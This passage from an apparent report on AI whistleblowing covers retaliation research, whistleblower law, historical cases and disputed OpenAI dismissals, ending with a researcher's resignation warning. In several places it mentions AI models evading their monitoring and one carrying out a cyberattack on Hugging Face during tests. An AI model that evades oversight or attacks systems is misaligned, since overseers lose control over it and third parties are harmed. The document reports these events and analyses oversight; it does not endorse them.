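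| Recipient | Main steps available | Speed in earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Delay or change a product, or drop a policy | OpenAI began changing its exit agreements within a week of the first report |
| Regulator | Demand records, inspect and penalise | The SEC received complaints about Madoff for 16 years |
| Court | Award damages or order someone to act | Juries ruled against Meta almost five years after Haugen's disclosures |
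| Legislature | Hold hearings and pass laws | Haugen testified two days after giving her name; SB 53 came more than a year after the Right to Warn letter |
| Press | Investigate and publish | Reporters can publish within days, but often spend months checking |
| Public | Vote, protest, or stop buying something | A boycott can start at once, but an election may be years away |

The company can usually act fastest on a warning because it controls the source of the danger. Thiokol's managers could have stopped the Challenger launch with one more phone call. But the company also pays for any delay, so it often has the strongest reason not to act, even though it has the most power to prevent the harm.

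There is some evidence that companies benefit from listening. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. This supports the idea that more reports might mean managers hear about problems early enough to fix them, rather than that the company has more problems.

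Stubben and Welch reported the size of the effect, based on an earlier version of the study, in a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*. Companies whose use of their reporting systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They found no sign that busier internal systems led to more reports to regulators, as some managers might fear.

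The association between heavier use of internal reporting systems and fewer lawsuits doesn't show that one caused the other. Companies that used their systems more were also more profitable, and a well-run company might both encourage complaints and give people fewer reasons to sue. Conversely, companies with serious problems should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of the benefit. A more basic difficulty is that lawsuits are an imperfect measure of harm. A manager who learns of a complaint early can fix the problem, but he can also settle quietly or prepare a better defence.

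The study also provides little evidence about forecasts of disaster, since about 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8% concerned workplace safety. A manager knows what to do about a supervisor who harasses people, but may have no idea how to respond to an engineer who thinks the company's whole line of research is dangerous.

A regulator can overrule a reluctant company, but only within its legal powers. If no rule covers the danger, an inspector may fully agree with a tip and still have nothing to enforce. This is one reason for a whistleblower to give a regulator an observation that matches a particular rule, even if their main worry is something larger.

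Courts can force a company to hand over documents and obey orders, which journalists cannot do. A judge can also temporarily block an activity within days if the harm is imminent. But somebody has to bring a case and identify a legal wrong, and judges are reluctant to act on distant or uncertain harm. Most lawsuits therefore come after the damage, when victims can show what they lost.

When no one has the power to act on a warning, legislators can create it by giving a regulator new powers or making a company liable. To do this, they need a majority and usually a draft bill. Europe and Britain had already drafted their internet safety laws when Haugen spoke, so their legislators could strengthen those drafts and vote on them. A whistleblower who reaches a legislature before anybody has written a bill may get a sympathetic hearing but see little action.

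Reporters can't stop a launch or fine anybody, but they can change what other recipients of a warning do. Facebook had known about its own research on teenagers for years, but it suspended its plan for a children's Instagram only after the newspaper series began. Publicity made it harder for the company to do nothing. Publicity can also harm an investigation, because a company that reads about the investigation has time to prepare for it.

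The public can sometimes act directly. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Although the process was invisible, anyone could act on the warning by buying other products, and many Americans did so before any law required it. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, and countries agreed in 1987 to limit the gases worldwide.

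### Broken commitments and general warnings about AI

Suppose an engineer reports that her company released a model without running a safety test it had publicly promised. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can act on her report without forming an opinion about superintelligence, by asking for the test records and seeking a penalty if there are none.

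The penalty may still be too small to matter. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, and a company that earns $1 billion a month takes in that much in less than an hour. Enforcing the promise may also do little about the danger, since the model might have passed the test, or the test might have missed the problem. The engineer's report is easy to act on, but acting on it might prevent only a small share of the harm she fears.

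A general warning of extinction concerns a far larger loss, but most people can do far less about it. A citizen can vote, protest or put pressure on politicians and companies. Suppose she thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a letter to her senator has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing this. If she values her own life at $10 million and counts nothing else, the letter is worth one cent to her. If she counts 340 million Americans equally, it is worth $3.4 million. She could therefore use the rule to justify either indifference or frantic activity, depending on whom she cares about and on a tiny probability that nobody can measure.

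The rule may also explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement about extinction and went on building more powerful models, which puzzles many critics. At a 10% risk, with the same loss of 1,000 and cost of 50, a pause is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than half of the expected harm. A company that paused alone might prevent very little, but a pause by all of them might prevent a great deal. An executive could therefore consistently refuse to pause alone and support a joint pause.

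This argument is convenient for people who profit from continuing. It also rests on the assumption that the disaster would come from somebody else's model. An employee who reports that her own company's model evaded its monitoring weakens that assumption, because a company can prevent harm from its own model by stopping. Unlike a general warning about the industry, such a report gives the executive a reason to act alone.

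People criticized for giving warnings too general to act on can reasonably reply that broad concern comes first and practical steps come later. The attorney general can enforce a safety framework only because legislators made it binding, and legislators are more willing to pass such laws when voters are worried. The ozone case offers some support, since public alarm helped make the 1978 ban politically easy.

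A warning with no immediate use may still prevent harm later. Suppose a report of a skipped test has a 40% chance of leading to action that prevents 1% of the expected harm, while a general warning has a 3% chance of leading to a law that prevents 20%. On average, the report prevents 0.4% of the harm and the general warning prevents 0.6%. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the result.

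The reply does less to justify leaving out the remedy. Worried voters can push legislators to act on AI without telling them what to do. The legislators may then pass whatever bill is ready, even if it does little about the danger in the warning. A whistleblower can make a useful law more likely by naming a particular measure or supporting one that specialists have already drafted.

### The warning about cryptography

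Some warnings about AI come with an obvious remedy. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital that believed the warning could update its software and strengthen its defences.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies themselves decided to speak, so this was not whistleblowing, and they consulted the American government about what to disclose and when. The case is a useful contrast because the public could check almost none of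 the statement. The companies did not say which methods were weak or how they had found the flaws, since attackers could have used that information.

The recipients nevertheless knew what to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already published new standards designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies said the weaknesses did not affect those standards. An organisation could switch to them without understanding the discovery.

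The warning also reached people in a sensible order. The companies told the American government first, and on December 2 it urged organisations to speed up the switch. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies endorsed that advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their own statement that the government's announcement had referred to their discoveries. Mileti and Sorensen found that people are most likely to believe a warning from a mixed group of officials and experts. Here, outsiders who could not see the evidence had the government's word as well as the companies'.

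Anthropic and OpenAI also said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, instead of several years later. Lindell and Perry describe how people decide to evacuate when they see their neighbours packing their cars. A company that changes its own plans gives a similar signal, and this one is credible because the switch takes a lot of engineering work.

The switch was worth making even for people who doubted the warning, because it also protects them against quantum computers. If switching costs an organisation 50 and that protection is worth 40 to it, the new warning has to justify only the remaining 10. If the danger would cause a loss of 1,000 and switching would fully prevent it, the organisation should switch once it thinks the danger is more than 1% likely, rather than the 5% it would need without the quantum protection.

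The companies were also careful not to raise too much alarm, saying there was no immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) treated this as a strong sign that internet security was not about to collapse. This reassurance may have prevented some needless fear, but it also gave busy organisations an excuse to wait.

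It is too early to call the warning a success. The American government and several large companies have responded, but mostly by giving advice and announcing plans, and the harm shrinks only as organisations switch to new cryptography. Even then, the new cryptography can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and may decode later.

Warnings that people could lose control of AI have no equivalent of the new standards. Hubinger's company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If other companies don't either, a government that believes him can't order everyone to adopt a safe version. It can pay for research, which may fail, or it can slow or stop development, which costs far more than replacing some software and works only if enough other countries cooperate. A whistleblower with this concern can still ask for a smaller step that is already available, such as letting an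 outside evaluator repeat a test that had worrying results before the company releases the model.

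## Retaliation, secrecy and politics: what silences or blunts a warning

An employee who wants an outside evaluator to repeat a worrying test may never ask, because she fears for her job, expects nobody to listen, or is constrained by contracts and trade secrets. These are barriers to speaking. If she does ask, her managers may refuse because they have promised customers the model by Friday, or they may tell everyone that she has always been difficult. A law that protects her job does not remove these barriers to being heeded.

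### What keeps insiders quiet

Fear of punishment is only one reason employees stay silent. In 2003 the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. Twelve of the 40 feared being seen as troublemakers, eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten worried that speaking up would be useless and nine feared punishment. The sample is too small to rank these reasons, but a ban on retaliation would address only the fear of punishment.

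Contracts can silence former employees, as OpenAI's exit agreements did. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that courts might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower. The threat of a lawsuit could still keep her quiet, since she would have to pay a lawyer to find out.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, wrote *Careless People*, a critical memoir about the company. Meta stopped her from promoting it by using an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private hearing instead of a court, but the book still became a bestseller. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes her appearance at a London arts centre in November 2025, where she mimed sealing her lips and let the other speaker answer whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook.

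Trade secrecy makes warnings rarer and, less visibly, makes those that do come out less convincing. An engineer who knows how a model evaded its monitoring may be unable to explain it without describing how the monitoring works, which is secret. She can then safely publish only her general opinion that the company neglects safety, which is the part of her warning that listeners can least check.

### How often employers retaliate

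Estimates of retaliation range from about a fifth of whistleblowers to more than four fifths. In a large study of Australian public agencies, published in 2008, 22% of employees who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. When the Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed American federal employees in 2010, about a third of those who had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or acts of reprisal. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, found a retaliation rate of 44% among American workers who reported misconduct in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who traced how frauds at large companies came to light, found that 82% of the employees named in their cases said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

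Much of this spread comes from whom the researchers counted. A survey of ordinary staff includes complaints that a manager quickly resolved, whereas a study of exposed corporate frauds includes only accusations that threatened somebody powerful. An AI engineer who accuses her company of endangering the public is closer to the second group. Surveys also define retaliation differently, and some include being snubbed by colleagues. The jump from 44% to 79% in three years seems too steep to reflect employers' behaviour alone, and 2020 was an unusual year for workplaces.

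Nearly all of these figures also rely on whistleblowers' own accounts, and whistleblowers can't see their managers' reasons. Someone passed over for promotion after complaining might have been passed over anyway, or might never learn that the complaint was the reason.

In 2005, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled the research on what predicts retaliation, using 193 correlations from 26 samples and 18,781 people. Circumstances, such as whether supervisors were supportive, predicted retaliation better than the whistleblower's personal characteristics did. Most factors were more strongly related to people's stated intention to report than to actual reporting. Surveys that ask employees what they would do about a dangerous model may therefore be poor predictors of their behavior.

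A 2008 study of a large American military base, by Michael Rehg, Marcia Miceli and colleagues, found more retaliation against women than against men. Among both, those who lacked support from others suffered more retaliation. Low power in the organisation was linked to retaliation only among men, and the seriousness of the wrongdoing only among women. Women who suffered retaliation were also more likely to report outside the organisation. Studies often find that external reporting and retaliation occur together, but this result suggests that some people may have gone outside because their employer had already punished them.

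### When an attack on the messenger backfires

Attacks on a speaker's character can make people doubt a claim even when they don't address the evidence. In two experiments published in 2018, Ralph Barnes and colleagues gave 638 people scientific claims along with criticism of either the evidence or the scientist. Criticism of the scientist could lower belief as much as criticism of the evidence, and an alleged conflict of interest lowered it about as much as alleged fraud.

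Dismissal also discredits a whistleblower by giving her a grudge. Listeners should therefore check when she first made the accusation. A memo she wrote before her dismissal can't be a product of anger about it, although an accusation she first makes afterwards might be.

But punishment can also give a warning more weight. If a whistleblower expected to be punished and spoke anyway, that is evidence she is sincere, as was Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his shares. The employer's reaction may also be evidence that the accusation is true. Suppose a company punishes 60% of people who make true accusations and 20% of those who make false ones. Punishment then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a listener who thought the accusation 17% likely should move to about 38%. If the company sues every critic, the ratio is 1 and a lawsuit should not change the listener's estimate. Companies have a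 reason to punish false accusations too, so the ratio is probably modest in most cases.

The best-known example of this second effect involves the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, ran the company's research until it dismissed him in March 1993. He later told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the company's chief executive had lied to Congress about whether nicotine was addictive. He also said the company used ammonia compounds to strengthen nicotine's effect and had kept an additive in pipe tobacco despite evidence that it caused cancer in animals.

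Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement with his employer, and CBS's lawyers feared that the company would sue the network for inducing him to break it. So in November 1995 *60 Minutes* broadcast its report without his interview.

Brown & Williamson sued Wigand, and investigators working for the company compiled a dossier of about 500 pages on his life, including accusations of shoplifting and false claims on his résumé. The company's representatives gave it to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters checked it and wrote on February 1, 1996, that many of the serious accusations rested on scant or contradictory evidence. The newspaper had already published Wigand's sworn testimony from a Mississippi lawsuit, and *60 Minutes* broadcast the full interview on February 4.

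If Wigand had lied on his résumé, listeners would have had some reason to doubt his word, but by then they also had the company's internal documents. In 1994 a paralegal named Merrell Williams had leaked thousands of pages of them, including a 1963 memo in which the company's general counsel called nicotine "an addictive drug".

In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Wigand was one of several causes, since states had begun suing in 1994, before he spoke in public. People also remember his case partly because the attack on him failed.

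### Li Wenliang and officials who need good news

Li Wenliang was an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital in China. On December 30, 2019, after seeing a patient's laboratory report, he told former classmates in a private chat group that seven people from a seafood market had SARS, a disease that had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. He soon added that it was a coronavirus whose exact type was still unknown, and he asked the group to warn their families. Many of his classmates were doctors, so they could act on the message by wearing masks the next morning.

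Screenshots spread within hours. On January 1 the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and state television repeated the announcement nationwide. On January 3 the police made Li sign a reprimand for making false statements that had "severely disturbed" social order. He went back to work, caught the virus from a patient, and died on February 7, aged 33.

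A warning can be wrong about a detail and still lead people to take the right precautions. The police were right that the disease was not SARS. But China's Supreme People's Court published a commentary on January 28 arguing that if the public had believed the rumour, people might have worn masks and avoided the market, which would have been the right response to the actual disease.

Officials already knew about the outbreak when Li wrote his warning. The city's health commission had sent urgent notices to hospitals that day, and it announced 27 cases of pneumonia the next day. But bad news was unwelcome during the annual political meetings for the city and province, which ran from January 6 to 17, and for most of that time the commission reported no new cases. The government confirmed that the virus was spreading between people on January 20 and closed off Wuhan three days later.

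Researchers led by Shengjie Lai later estimated that taking the same measures a week earlier would have prevented 66% of China's cases up to the end of February, and three weeks earlier, 95%. These figures come from a model, and nobody can show that leaving Li alone would have brought the measures forward by even a day. The broadcast about the eight "rumourmongers" probably did more harm than the reprimand, because it showed doctors across the country what might happen to them if they spoke up.

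Li's punishment eventually made him far more famous than his message would have. His death caused widespread public anger, and in March investigators from Beijing found the reprimand improper. The police withdrew it and apologised to his family. This vindicated him, but two months too late to reduce the harm he had warned about.

Executives can have the same interest in good news that officials have. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on October 29. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees had warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

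If this account is right, the employees had an observation, an obvious remedy and a recipient with full power to act, and a deadline still took priority. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers have an advantage when they know what they are looking for, so better monitoring might not have done as well during the old tests. But the result suggests that the employees were asking for something useful.

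Party loyalty can stop people from considering a warning at all. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge welfare proposals and told some of them which party supported each one. Liberal students favoured a harsh policy if they thought Democrats backed it, and conservative students favoured a generous one if they thought Republicans did. Most said the content of the policy had persuaded them.

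Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) when it was introduced in the US Senate, so American politicians had not split neatly by party over AI whistleblowers at that point. But only Democrats signed the letter to Altman. A whistleblower has some control over whether her warning becomes partisan, because she can brief members of both parties before either takes up her case.

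### Company channels and three disputed dismissals

Internal channels are meant to let employees raise concerns without these public battles. OpenAI's published policy forbids retaliation, but Transformer criticises it for offering few specific guarantees and for relying on the same legal team that would have to defend the company. Most OpenAI employees work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they may lose valuable future payouts if it does.

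In December 2025, Anthropic was about to publish its own whistleblowing policy. Karl Koch, the founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wanted to see whether it would promise statistics on how many people use the reporting channels and what happens to their reports, which OpenAI had not promised. An employee would learn much more from these numbers than from the wording of a policy. Koch said that another company, which he would not name, had answered his group's campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

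Staff judge a reporting channel mostly by what happens to the people who use it, and OpenAI's staff have seen several disputed cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the company's superalignment team until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. In an interview that June, he said he had written a memo calling the company's security inadequate against theft by foreign governments. He shared the memo with board members after a security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning. It later dismissed him over a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive before sending it. He also said the company told him that the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

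OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". It disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to these concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which it gave as the reason. She flatly denies the accusation.

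OpenAI dismissed three more employees at the start of October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said she was told that she had opened an executive's e-mail. She said that she had received access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it.

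Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI told NPR that all three fired researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI says in Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also shared an internal memo that strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations on monitoring and outside evaluators.

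Constantin adds that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had worked with METR on the investigation. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it gave the company a reason to worry, and it deleted messages that could have shown whether the researchers leaked anything, which would have been their best defence if they hadn't.

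Outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether any of these dismissals was retaliation. Suppose a company dismisses 2% of its staff every three months for ordinary reasons. If it never retaliates, an employee who objects to a launch has a 2% chance of losing her job in the next three months. If it also punishes one objector in five, her chance is about 22%. Her dismissal would be almost 11 times as likely if the company retaliates, so it looks like strong evidence. But if 50 employees have objected to something, there is a 64% chance that the company will dismiss at least one of them in that time for ordinary reasons, and reporters will write about that dismissal.

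Three dismissals at once, all on safety teams, are harder to put down to chance. They could be retaliation for working closely with outsiders, or the result of a single investigation that caught three people breaking the same rule. Written reasons would help separate these explanations, but Korbak says he received none. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence.

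The effect on remaining staff is the same whoever is right. In their joint letter, the three said colleagues had become "afraid to speak". An employee who can't tell which conversation led to Korbak losing his job will probably avoid any conversation that might have been the reason.

### What the law protects

Someone who warns that an AI model may escape its developers' control usually can't point to a law that her employer has broken, as someone who reports forged safety records can. Sayidali and colleagues describe legal protections for whistleblowers as a patchwork. The federal law that Teresa Chambers relied on covers dangers as well as violations of the law, but it protects only government employees. Protections for private workers mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws cover only violations.

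Lawmakers have tried to close this gap in different ways. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects reports of certain catastrophic risks as well as violations. The European Union's AI Act instead requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting a danger can itself be a violation. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report such violations since August 2, 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill in early December 2026, would protect reports of danger throughout the United States.

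| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | For catastrophic risks, employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents; for violations, all employees | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, volunteers and job applicants | Current and former employees; a version in the defence bill adds contractors |
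| What the person must believe | With reasonable cause, that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation | With reasonable grounds, that the information is true and concerns a breach, including one that is very likely to happen | Reasonably, that there is a violation or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Which recipients count | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority; the public under certain conditions | Government officials, including Congress, and people inside the company |
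| What remedy follows | A lawsuit, court orders and lawyers' fees; a fine of up to $10,000 | Compensation and temporary court protection; each country sets its own penalties | Reinstatement, back pay and compensation |

The warning about monitoring at OpenAI shows how these differences might matter in practice. Under SB 53, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight is a catastrophic risk only if it could cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. An employee who expected a smaller attack would have done better to argue that poor monitoring violated OpenAI's published safety framework, since any employee may report a violation of it.

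In the EU, she would have needed only to believe on reasonable grounds that the company was failing in its duty to reduce risk, without estimating deaths or financial damage. But the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and most people who build frontier models work in the United States.

The federal bill would probably have protected her best, since an attack on another company's servers is a fairly specific danger. It would do less to protect someone who warns of extinction. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill, which covers "substantial and specific" dangers, would not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms", and the judges in the Chambers case read the same phrase that way. Neither American text would protect her if she took her story to a newspaper.

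SB 53 addresses the difficulty of proving retaliation. Under the California Legislature's text, *CA SB53*, an employee who sues has to show only that her protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order temporary protection, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to grant it. This could help someone in the position of the executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, if her concerns fell within the law. It would help less with conversations like those between Korbak and METR, because the law does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports.

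The law also requires large developers to have an internal channel through which employees who handle serious risks can report anonymously. The developer must tell the employee every month what it has done about the report, and must share reports with its directors every quarter, except with a director whom the report accuses. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly and have no protection under SB 53 if her name came out.

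The $10,000 fine for retaliation is too small to deter companies. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum SB 53 counts as large, takes in that much about every eleven minutes. Lawsuits are the greater threat. It is also unclear what a protected report would achieve, because California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

Congress has moved slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* mentions a letter from 22 groups urging the committee in charge of the bill to act. In June 2026 two of the bill's sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that none of the three most serious broader AI bills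 under discussion would override stronger state laws, so California's protections would remain in force.

### The case against wide protection

Companies have good reasons to object to a law that would protect any disclosure about danger. Bullock and Arnold, who support the federal bill, accept that a law without limits could let a disgruntled employee give a rival important technical secrets and call it whistleblowing. The rival could even pay for them. Investors would be less willing to fund expensive safety research if any competitor could get the results this way.

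Security is a stronger objection for AI than for most industries. An exact account of how a model got past its safeguards may help others bypass them. Aschenbrenner himself warned in his memo that foreign governments might steal OpenAI's secrets, and employees are one route for such theft. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The allegation concerns a different employee and is not evidence against the three researchers, but it helps to explain why the company might react harshly to private chats with outsiders.

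Protection also attracts bad-faith claims. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a safety complaint first and make her manager prove that her dismissal is unrelated to it. Easy protection encouraged false reports in the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues. All three texts require reasonable cause in some form, which is a sensible defence. SB 53 also lets a company discipline or dismiss an employee for unrelated conduct even while a court order protects her.

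These objections are a much better reason to limit who may receive secret information than to limit which dangers count. An official with a duty of confidentiality can learn exactly how a safeguard failed without any rival finding out. A threshold of 50 casualties doesn't protect trade secrets, because a report about 49 deaths would reveal no more about the model than a report about 51.

But a confidential recipient is useful only if he can follow the argument and act on it. The SEC received detailed complaints about Madoff for years and failed to stop him. Under the EU Directive, a whistleblower may go to the press and keep her protection if an authority takes no appropriate action, usually within three months, or immediately if the danger to the public is imminent. The two American texts have no such provision, so an employee whose report sits unread in the attorney general's office would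 have to stay silent or risk losing her job.

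## One warning tested against every condition: Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon took his warning straight to the public instead of to an official. On the evening of September 8, 2026, he announced in a seven-post thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, had studied mathematics at Cambridge. For about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which an AI model learns from enormous amounts of text. Many of the best-known researchers to leave such companies with a warning had worked on safety, according to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, but Coxon had helped build the abilities that now frightened him.

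### What he wrote and what he asked for

In his first post, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press admitted their fear in private. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had taken it in, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

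Coxon's requests ranged from mild to drastic. He asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes two later posts. Coxon wrote in one that nobody should launch the final stage of AI development "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat), and in the other that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He told TIME that he wanted, at minimum, an agreement among the leading companies not to speed up recursive self-improvement.

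Coxon's thread gave a harm and a rough date, but no probability. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied with his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He posted it about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in X's post IDs, so most people who saw the story saw the resignation and the number together.

Coxon's resignation spread much further than any earlier one of its kind. The first post had more than 100 million views by the next morning, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and 169 million by September 13. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His post reached about one million views in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break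 the internet* (2026).

By those figures, Coxon had 28 times as many views as Leike and 169 times as many as Sharma. But views are a crude measure of audience, because one person can account for several and X's software decides who sees a post. Reposts take a deliberate click. Coxon's post had about 164,000 reposts after five days, and Sharma's had about 5,000 after two. Coxon's therefore had about 33 times as many, which is still a very large gap but only a fifth of the gap in views.

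### What he was in a position to know

Coxon had been an insider for three years, but mostly at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had spent only four months at Anthropic. Critics said six weeks, and paddo cites a report that he had joined in July, which would mean about two months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the forecast of extinction, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) he complained of lies about Coxon's time at Anthropic, possibly based on an inaccurate AI-written profile. He also called it absurd to describe somebody with more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI as an entry-level employee.

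Four months was long enough for Coxon to learn what his colleagues thought, which made him a good witness for this part of the thread. He told TIME that he had discussed his decision with many colleagues before leaving, and that they broadly agreed the industry's course carried significant risks. Marcus also thought Coxon could testify to common opinion inside the two companies, though some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside his expertise.

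The claim about colleagues' beliefs is also the one that current employees confirmed. Hubinger and Samuel Marks agreed with it, and Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate". All three know what they and the people around them believe. Their agreement makes it very likely that fear of extinction is common and sincere among Anthropic's researchers, but it is much weaker evidence that the fear is justified.

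A reader could still reasonably have changed her estimate of the danger, even though the thread contained no new evidence about AI. In the earlier example, the listener's doubt about the engineer's sincerity kept her estimate at about 7%. If Coxon and his colleagues convinced her that such people mean what they say, the engineer's warning would justify an estimate of about 17%. She should raise her estimate for this reason only once, however many sincere employees come forward, because people who share information and a culture add little to one another's testimony.

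Coxon was a weaker witness to irresponsible conduct. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. He had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest, according to the Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Queally (2026).

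The admission damages the claim that "neither company is acting responsibly", at least if readers took it to mean that Anthropic had skipped a test or hidden a result. It also makes Coxon look more honest, since someone who wanted to hurt the company would hardly have volunteered it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, offers a reading that fits both statements: Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake, and he thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. On that reading, he objects to the race itself, and even a perfectly run Anthropic would still be part of it.

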